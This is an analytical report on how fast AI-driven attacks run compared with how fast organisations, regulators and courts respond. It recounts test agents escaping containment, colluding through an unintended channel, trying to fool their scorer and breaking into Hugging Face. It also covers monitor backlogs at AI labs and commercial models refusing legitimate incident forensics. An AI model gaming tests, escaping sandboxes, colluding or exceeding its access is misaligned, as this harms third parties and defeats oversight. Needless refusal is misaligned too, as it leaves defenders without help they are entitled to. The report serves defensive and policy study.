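The December runs do show how much time GPT-6 Astra saved by working without stopping. It finished in 42.6 hours. A person working at the same pace for eight hours each weekday, from nine on a Monday morning, would finish shortly before noon the following Monday, 171 hours after starting.

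Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the caveats. The machines were running automatic protection software, but there was no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

With a live security team, some runs would probably have ended early. Others might have taken longer, because an intruder trying to avoid notice often has to hold back. In the April test, AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm, so the model gained nothing by being careful. However, AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve on the December results.

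If the intruder's first action had raised an alarm, a defender would have had about 15 hours to respond to the median GPT-6.2 Astra run and just over five hours to respond to the fastest. That is enough time for a well-staffed team that works through the night, but not for an office where nobody reads alerts at the weekend.

Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign gives times from real attacks. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a stolen database, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign and that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

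On the strict definition, the campaign ran at machine speed only between approvals. The review times exclude how long Claude waited for each review to begin. If Claude finished at 2 a.m. and the operator came back at 9 a.m., a ten-minute review would have delayed the attackers by just over seven hours.

### The parts that a faster model leaves alone

A general objection to talk of machine speed is that an attack's surroundings determine much of its pace. Files move only as fast as the network carries them, so copying a terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Some attacks also have to wait for a victim to do something, such as answer the phone. According to Kutscher, attackers got in through a deceptive phone call in 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

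Failed attempts take time too. Claude often overstated its findings during the espionage campaign and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although the models of December 2026 didn't need anyone to check their results in AISI's tests.

Physical processes can delay the effects of an AI system's actions. An agent can switch off a cold store within a second, but the food takes hours to warm up. Anyone who notices in the first hour can switch the cooling back on without losing any food.

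Amdahl's law shows how much these delays matter. The computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward the idea in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer gives diminishing returns. If a fraction p of a job's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

An intrusion might last ten hours, with eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for the surroundings to respond, so p is 0.8. If an AI system thinks 50 times faster, the eight hours shrink to about 10 minutes, but the two hours of waiting remain. The intrusion then takes about 2.2 hours, which is only 4.6 times faster. Thinking 500 times faster would save less than nine more minutes, and the total cannot fall below two hours however fast the thinking becomes.

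That limit helps the defender. A team that needs four hours to respond would have stopped the ten-hour intrusion but not the 2.2-hour one. If the two hours of waiting are unavoidable and the alarm sounds at the start, a team that reliably responds within an hour and a half would stop both, as well as the same intrusion by any later model.

The size of the unavoidable part in real attacks is much less certain. In the espionage example, with the slowest review (10 minutes) and the shortest stretch of AI work (60 minutes), speeding up Claude's part alone could make that stage at most seven times faster. With the quickest review and the longest stretch of work, the limit would be about 120 times. Both limits are too high, because Claude's hours must have included some waiting for other computers to reply.

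CrowdStrike's record of an intruder reaching a second machine in 27 seconds is evidence against relying heavily on delays from the network environment. That network delayed the step by at most 27 seconds. Other networks may cause longer delays, but a defender can't assume that every step includes a long one.

### How attackers shorten the wait

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, but an attacker can sometimes shorten it. Suppose the two hours in the example consist of four separate half-hour waits. If none depends on the result of another, four copies can wait at the same time, and the whole intrusion takes about 40 minutes instead of 2.2 hours. If each wait has to end before the next can begin, extra copies save no time.

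Running copies in parallel helps most when attempts often fail. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's April network, so an attacker trying repeatedly would need three or four attempts on average. Ten copies starting together would have about a 97% chance of at least one success in the time a single attempt takes. This assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. Copies also don't help with a task the model can't do. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every time it tried Zero Energy.

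Ten copies in one network also give the defenders ten chances to detect the attack. If each copy has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance that at least one does is 89%. An attacker can avoid this by sending the copies to different victims. Thirty copies could carry out the 2.2-hour intrusion at thirty companies in the same 2.2 hours, while a single team attacking them one after another would need 66 hours. Each company would still face one intruder and have as long to respond as before. But a security firm that looked after all thirty would have to handle thirty intrusions at the same time.

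An intruder who prepares in advance can get much of the waiting done while nobody is looking. If the intruder in the example does all the thinking and an hour and three quarters of the waiting during the previous week, only 15 minutes are left for the day of the attack. Someone else may even have done the preparation. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after one break-in may therefore leave less preparation for the next intruder to do.

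Defenders can detect an attack while it is being prepared. An intruder might leave tools in a network in March and use them in June for an attack that takes 15 minutes. Incident reports measure dwell time from the break-in, so they would count three months rather than 15 minutes. That gives defenders a long time to find the tools, if someone is looking for them.

AI systems can't get around some delays by running more copies or starting the wait early. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions is the same length however many copies are running, and it begins only when somebody requests the deletion. If an intruder makes the request early, the pending deletion stays on the owner's dashboard for two days.

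## How long organisations take to notice and contain an attack

Holding a deletion on a dashboard for 48 hours gives the owner time to cancel it, but only if somebody looks at the dashboard. Any barrier that delays an attack has the same limitation. How an organisation uses the time depends on how quickly news of the attack reaches a person who can act, and on what that person decides.

### The steps between a signal and a stop

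Incident response is the work an organisation does between the first sign of an attack and the end of it. It usually has five steps:

1. Signal. A sensor or program records something unusual, such as a login from a new country.
2. Triage. An analyst, or another program, judges whether the signal is a real problem and how urgent it is.
3. Escalation. The news reaches someone with the authority to act, often through a page, an alarm that goes to whoever is on duty.
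4. Decision. That person chooses whether to stop something, and what.
5. Containment. Staff or software cut off the account, machine or network that the attacker is using.

Detection time, D, normally covers signal, triage and escalation, while reaction time, R, covers decision and containment. A sensor may pick up an intruder within a second, but if nobody reads the alert until Monday, D includes the whole weekend.

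Waiting can account for much of a slow response. Suppose a suspicious login sets off an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday. An analyst needs ten minutes to check it and five to reach a manager. The manager takes twenty minutes to decide, and disabling the account takes one. The work adds up to 36 minutes, but if nobody reads the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, the response takes more than 63 hours. Checking the alert twice as fast would shorten it by only five minutes.

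Triage is slow partly because most alerts can be false even when the detection software is accurate. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, of which ten belong to an attack. Software that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events produces about 1,010 alerts, 99% of them false. Prophet Security, which sells security tools, estimates in its blog post *The Hugging Face Breach* that one analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift. At 25 each, the company would need about 40 analysts a day to investigate every alert. It could make the software less sensitive, but the software would then miss some of the attack.

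Deciding whether to stop a system is difficult because stopping it has a definite cost, while the harm from letting it run is only possible. If stopping costs C, an unstopped attack costs L, and p is the probability that the attack is real, stopping is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. If stopping costs $10,000 and an attack could cost $1 million, the threshold is 1%. A person on duty may want to be much surer than that, since colleagues are likely to complain about an unnecessary shutdown. Any attack continues while that person gathers more evidence.

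Containment can take longer than disabling one account. An intruder with other ways in will keep using them, and will know from the loss of the account that somebody is looking. Responders therefore sometimes wait until they have found every way in before closing any. The delay is reasonable against an intruder who does little from day to day, but harmful against one who takes over another machine every half hour.

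### How long intruders stay before anyone finds them

The most widely quoted measure of detection is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. In Mandiant's investigations the median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, which Kutscher thinks probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intruder they no longer had a record of the break-in.

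Victims were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. In the other 48%, someone outside the organisation told them.

Lohn's model of barriers gives a rough estimate of how likely a fast attack is to finish before anyone discovers it. If half of the intruders are still undiscovered after 14 days, the chance for an attack lasting t days is 2^(−t/14). For an attack of 15.4 hours, the median time GPT-6.2 Astra needed in AISI's hardest test, that chance is 97%. An attacker who worked ten times faster would raise it only to 99.7%, so when discovery takes weeks, attackers who already finish within a day gain little from more speed. To bring the chance down to 10%, defenders would have to cut the median discovery time to about four and a half hours.

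The 97% figure is probably too high for a busy intruder. Many of the intruders in Mandiant's figures did little for long periods, and an attacker who acts every minute gives defenders more to notice.

The 2025 dwell time figures also omit intruders who broke in that year and are still undiscovered, so the typical stay may be longer than the median. Better detection can even make the figures look worse, because a team that improves its search methods and finds three intruders from the previous year adds three very long stays. This could explain some of the rise from 11 to 14 days, since companies were also finding more of the intrusions themselves.

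Extortionists, by contrast, pull the median dwell time down because they announce themselves. A criminal who has encrypted a company's files leaves a ransom note, and the dwell time ends when somebody reads it. Suppose staff at various companies find five intruders after 30 days each, and six extortionists reveal themselves after 5 days each. The median for all eleven is 5 days, although staff took 30 days to find each intruder they detected themselves. A short dwell time can therefore result from a fast attacker rather than fast detection.

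Dwell time ends at discovery, so it excludes the time spent deciding on a response and carrying it out. Two companies that each find an intruder on day 14 have the same dwell time, even if one removes the intruder in an hour and the other takes three days.

### More flags than people can read

AI companies have a similar problem with monitoring their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that the companies have published. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. Each week, automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) as potentially harmful, or one or two in every thousand. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50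 of them a week.

If 5,000 flags needed a person's attention and staff could read 50 a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks, and the average flag would go unread for about 50 weeks. At that rate, reading a single week's 100,000 flags would take more than 38 years, and another 100,000 would arrive each week. Hiring enough people to double the rate would reduce the number left unread each week from 99,950 to 99,900.

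Most of the flags may be trivial, and Anthropic's filter is meant to put the worst cases at the top. If the filter puts a dangerous transcript among the 50, a person reads it that week; otherwise, probably nobody ever does. Even a perfect filter would only help people learn from a brief episode after it was over, unless urgent flags also reached someone within minutes. The weekly totals do not show how often urgent flags reach someone that quickly.

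Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's own reporting that only between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions went forward for human review. They argue that the agents do so much work, so quickly, that reviewers must either approve things they have not properly checked or pass the checking to more AI.

Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce human review. Anthropic has reported that around 80% of the time in Claude's sessions goes to waiting for a person's input, so removing all of that waiting would make the sessions about five times faster. A company that keeps people in the process gives up that speed, and may fear that its competitors will remove them.

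### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and data. Both companies published detailed timelines, so this is an unusually good case for studying how long it takes to notice and contain an attack.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages through a channel nobody had meant to provide, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face,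 according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The table gives the main intervals, with times in UTC. The times of the first and last recorded actions come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The other times come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A cluster is a group of servers that administrators manage together.

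| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI sees agents using the internet without permission (about 26 May) | Agents first extract data from inside Hugging Face's servers (11 July, 04:38) | About 6½ weeks |
| Agents gain administrator access to a shared service at OpenAI (26 June, 20:15) | OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July, 19:50) | 9 days |
| OpenAI brings the rebuilt service online (6 July, 01:16) | Agents reach the internet again (8 July, 00:06) | 47 hours |
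| First recorded action of the attack (9 July, 02:28) | Last recorded action (13 July, 14:14) | 108 hours |
| Agents first extract data from inside Hugging Face's servers (11 July, 04:38) | Last recorded action (13 July, 14:14) | 58 hours |
| Agents first run a command on Hugging Face's servers (11 July, 16:07) | Agents have full control of several clusters (early 12 July) | Under 13 hours |
| Last recorded action (13 July, 14:14) | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion (16 July) | 3 days |
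| Last recorded action (13 July, 14:14) | OpenAI realises that its agents were involved (20 July) | 7 days |

The whole attack lasted 108 hours, which is too long to count as a brief episode. But the most important part, from the first command on Hugging Face's servers to control of several clusters, was short enough to count as one.

### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent received a task that needed files from the internet, which it couldn't reach, and tried to get round the restriction. Within a week, agents were leaving each other requests for help. An internal team noticed these messages and some unauthorised internet use around 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and later events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

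A clearer warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders correctly traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The alert was escalated, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI's report records this advice but not the reasons for it. The staff may have thought that agents in a hacking test were doing roughly what the test required. If so, faster alerts would not have solved the problem, because the people who could respond already knew about the activity and judged it acceptable.

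The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded the shared service late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access. This time the responders acted quickly. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt version was running less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

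The team closed the known weaknesses within a day or so, which was a good response by the usual measures. But OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident detection and response. The team had repaired the service without establishing why hundreds of agents meant to work separately had been cooperating. The same kind of agents then went back to work on the same kind of task.

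The next useful alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The agents were still active in the meantime, and at 14:43 they were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

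Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected this with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because somebody had used them in the attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

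Stopping everything took even longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

### The weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had far less warning. The agents first extracted data from its servers in the early hours of Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded action was 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon. That is shorter than Schwartau's unattended 64-hour weekend.

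Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). But nobody raised the priority of these signals as they should have, and the signals were not connected to one another while the attack was under way.

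It is also likely that no alert paged anyone that weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not say so directly, but it lists as an improvement that a serious signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that this was not the case before.

Hugging Face's disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, detection took at least 43 hours from the first theft of data. The security team then cut off the agents' network access, and the agents' last action came at 14:14 that day, so the reaction took at most about 14 hours. Even on this cautious estimate, Hugging Face took about three times as long to notice the attack as to stop it.

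The agents did less damage than the delay might suggest. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, though they also copied some of the company's private source code. The damage was limited partly because of the agents' goals. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face found that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An intruder trying to destroy data would have had the same 58 hours, so the limited damage is weak evidence that the response was fast enough.

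### How the defenders used AI

Hugging Face credits AI with finding the attack. Its system uses a language model to separate real problems from everyday noise in security signals, and it identified the break-in by linking several of these signals. The automated triage succeeded, but only after most of the damage had occurred.

AI made a clearer difference to the investigation. Hugging Face had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 actions which ones had succeeded, which credentials the attacking agents had taken and which activity was a distraction. AI agents did this in hours, and the company says it would usually have taken days. Investigators grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. If every cluster had needed a full investigation, a single analyst handling 25 a shift would have needed about 251 shifts.

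The quality of the analysis mattered as well as its speed. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered, because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A company that changed only the secrets found by that search would have left the rest usable.

The defenders also lost time to model refusals, which the attackers did not face. Hugging Face first gave the logs to leading commercial models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It now advises other organisations to choose and test such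 a model before they need it.

Quick analysis of the log helped Hugging Face find out what it had to repair, but the agents had already had two and a half days over the weekend to act.

### Whether speed or slow escalation decided the outcome

The attack involved about 17,600 actions in 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour or under three a minute, which is not especially fast. A person typing a command every 30 seconds would need 147 hours to issue 17,600, so about four people working eight hours a day could have done it in the same four and a half days, though they would have had little time to think about what to type.

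The average also hides a lot of variation. According to noze's daily figures, the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July, less than one a minute, and 7,677 on 11 July, more than five a minute. The 17,600 includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so the real total may be higher. Most of those actions failed. The agents relied less on very high speed than on being able to keep trying for days, in many places at once, despite the failures.

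The agents' speed affected how far the attack went. Suppose they had worked at a tenth of their actual pace from 16:07 on Saturday, when they first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. By 14:14 on Monday, they would have got only as far as the real agents did in 4.6 hours, at about 20:45 on Saturday. By then, the real agents had taken some important credentials, but they did not gain administrator access to several clusters until 22:43. Hugging Face would have cut off the slower agents before they reached that stage.

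The lack of a response over the weekend also mattered. If a responder had been paged and had cut the network connection two hours after that first command, the agents would have failed to gain control of the clusters, even at full speed. Slower agents would also have failed, but a faster response was within Hugging Face's power.

Speed mattered much less at OpenAI. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and even agents working several times more slowly could have continued the run, because people had decided not to stop it. Stopping it that day might not have been enough, because when OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July, the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The company needed to understand what the agents were doing as well as stop them, and it had had since late May to do so.

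Marius Horatau, a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that the incident was "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". OpenAI put a model trained to find weaknesses into an environment that was not built to contain one, and then told it to be persistent. Horatau also criticises OpenAI's clean-up for leaving behind the material needed to repeat the compromise. Earlier agents had left that material where anyone in the environment could read it, which allowed agents to use it to regain administrator access on 19 July.

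Others see the incident as a warning about what comes next. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last. OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that limited human attention will slow it down. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by noze, ends with "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

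These views are largely compatible. Horatau is right about why the attack could happen, since better decisions in May, June or early July would probably have prevented it. But organisations have always made such mistakes, and many have escaped the consequences because no attacker found the mistakes in time. Hundreds of persistent agents are more likely to find them, so a company can lose control of its systems over a weekend because of an error that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

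OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour, and to page them at any hour for the most severe cases. If the paged teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If everyone meets these targets, a pause comes within about an hour of detection, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

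The new rule may help more by changing how staff decide than by saving time. On 27 June the activity continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. Staff must now pause a test unless somebody shows that the activity is harmless, which helps when a pause causes little disruption and the possible harm is large.

OpenAI also calculates that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches a known attack than one that catches a new one. The page would have helped only if the people who received it had acted on it. An hour is also too slow for an attack that can take over a company's clusters in ten minutes, though it is fast enough for one that takes six or seven hours.

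Public institutions took even longer to respond. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI issued a brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the last recorded action, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November, eighteen weeks after that action.

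## How long regulators and courts take

Agents took over a company's clusters in an evening. A scientific brief followed after ten weeks and a lawsuit after eighteen, but neither was an attempt to stop the agents, which had finished long before, so these delays don't show how quickly institutions can intervene. To judge whether public institutions can catch harm while it is happening, it helps to measure separately how soon a company has to report an incident, how soon an authority can order a stop, and how soon a court decides.

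### When a company has to report an incident

The EU AI Act treats some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. Under Article 73, a company that provides a high-risk system has at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must report sooner if it establishes before the deadline that its system probably caused the harm, and it can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

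Article 73 probably does not bind anyone yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted that July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The amendment also exempts most systems already on the market by those dates, unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, it leaves almost nothing for Article 73 to apply to in December 2026.

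The large models behind most AI agents come under a different part of the Act, which requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

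| Rule | Time allowed | Clock starts when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | The company becomes aware of the incident | Formally applies, but probably to almost no systems yet |
| EU code of practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary, with a binding duty behind it |
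| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident, or the danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's office | In force from 1 January 2027 |

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, not from when the harm begins. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that the agents were its own. Counting from that day, the code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach fell on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. A developer could have met both by reporting 12 and 22 days after the agents' last action.

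OpenAI was quicker than that and told the public on 21 July. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write that it also informed the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large models. They argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

Many smaller episodes fall outside the rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common types of agent by the duties that apply to them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent usually isn't, even if it can deploy software and manage servers. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS therefore probably would not have required a report under Article 73.

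Starting the reporting deadline when a company learns of a problem is fair, since nobody can report what they don't know about, but it can reward companies for not looking. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its systems closely produces evidence that regulators later use against it, and that it could plausibly claim ignorance if it monitored them loosely. Companies will "naturally prefer ignorance" when knowledge comes too late to prevent the harm but early enough to establish blame.

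The report need not take long to write. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, New York will ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Most of the delay comes before anyone at the company knows that a reportable event has happened.

### From a report to an order to stop

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists "quick action" among the aims of Article 73. The national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, which can include taking the system off the market. The limits therefore allow 22 days between the company becoming aware of an incident and the authority acting in ordinary cases, and nine days in the most urgent ones, during which a harm that doubled daily would grow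 512-fold.

The European Union's amendment gives the AI Office supervision of products built on a model made by the same company, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A national authority that suspects that such a product breaks the rules has to ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach. It can fine a company up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company disobeys an order.

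These steps protect companies from hasty or mistaken orders, and an authority can skip some of them in an emergency. For example, EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product, except in urgent cases.

Regulators can act within days, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023. On 20 March, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal details. On 30 March, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, without hearing the company first, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy about a day later. The authority also objected, as Reed and colleagues describe, that ChatGPT had been including personal data in its answers without a legal basis since its launch four months earlier.

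The Commission's response to the incidents of 2026 has been slower. In late November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter, several campaign groups and researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow these requests with stronger measures, up to fines and removal from the market.

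The Commission had a partial excuse, since its power to fine developers of large models began only on 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack ended. Asking questions is also a sensible response to an attack that is already over, though it would be a poor response to one still under way.

In the United States, SB 53 relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and gives no official the power to halt a model. New York's law will give the state's financial regulator broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law's practical reach therefore depends partly on rules the regulator has not yet issued.

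### The Grok images of January 2026

The best test so far of how fast regulators act against an ongoing AI harm involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit any photograph posted there with Grok. Users began asking it to undress people, and Grok produced sexualised images of real women without their consent, and in some cases of children.

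The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, based on a sample of 20,000 images. The New York Times used a more cautious method and estimated 1.8 million over nine days. Both figures are extrapolations, and they work out to between 200,000 and 275,000 images a day.

| Date in January 2026 | Event | Days since 29 December |
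|---|---|---|
| 2 | French ministers refer the images to prosecutors; India's government gives X 72 hours to act | 4 |
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for a reply | 7 |
| 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users | 11 |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | 12 and 13 |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
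| 14 | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing | 16 |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | 28 |

Governments responded quickly by their usual standards. Several countries reacted within a week, and two had blocked the service within a fortnight. But at the campaign group's average rate of roughly 270,000 sexualised images a day, Grok would have made over a million by the day of the French and Indian complaints, and nearly 2 million by the day Ofcom contacted X.

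The formal investigations all began after X had imposed its first restriction. Regulators may still have influenced that decision, since X made the change on the day of Ofcom's deadline and probably expected worse consequences if it did nothing. X was also under pressure from the press and several governments, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The restriction was incomplete, because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

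The first effective restriction took eleven days, even though the case was in some ways an easy one for regulators. The harm was public, so they did not need to wait for a report. The company was well known and could change its software centrally. Each image also needed a user to request it, so the harm grew only in proportion to the delay.

The EU's July amendment specifically bans companies from selling AI systems that foreseeably produce such images of real people unless they have reasonable safeguards against it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the episode. It could not help the people in the January pictures, but it may stop another company from releasing a similar tool.

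### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

A court case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how long the slower route can take. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon objected that it had never permitted this and that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the accounts belonged to its users, who had given permission.

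Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025, seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the disputed conduct until a full trial. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026, 125 days later, having found strong evidence that Perplexity's agent was entering accounts without Amazon's authorisation. She delayed its effect for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. An appeals court then suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's request for a longer pause, so Perplexity still did not have to stop nineteen weeks after Amazon sued.

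This timetable was understandable. The law was unsettled, and both sides had serious arguments. An early injunction could have crippled Perplexity's product, which would have been worse than the delay if Perplexity eventually won. Waiting was tolerable for Amazon because it could measure its losses and seek damages later.

The technical dispute moved faster than the lawsuit. According to Amazon's complaint, Amazon blocked the agent with new software in August 2025, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the block. At that pace, the two companies could have made more than a hundred moves and countermoves between the suit's filing and the judge's order.

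### What a judge needs for an emergency order

Courts can act much faster when they have to. In a US federal court, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it, without hearing from the other side. The applicant must show, with specific facts stated under oath, that immediate and irreparable harm would follow before the other side could reply. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days, which limits the harm from a mistaken order.

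In February 2010 Microsoft used this procedure against Waledac, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. Microsoft filed its request on 22 February, and the judge granted it the same day. The order told Verisign, which runs the registry of .com addresses, to disable more than 270 addresses that the criminals used to send commands to the computers. Within days, most of the infected computers had lost contact with the criminals.

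Before signing such an order, a judge normally wants an identified defendant, evidence, and someone able to carry the order out. In the Waledac case, Microsoft didn't know who the criminals were and sued them as "John Does", but it could name Verisign, which was able to carry out the order and had no reason to refuse. Microsoft got the order the same day, but it relied on evidence from months of investigation, so the hours the court took were a small part of the total. The order only cut the connection and left the malicious software on the victims' computers.

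An AI agent can make each of these harder to supply. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose agents had attacked it until a week after the attack ended. A lawyer might have asked for a court order against the companies whose computers the agents were using, if anyone had identified those companies. But the security team probably cut the agents off faster than a lawyer could have drafted the request.

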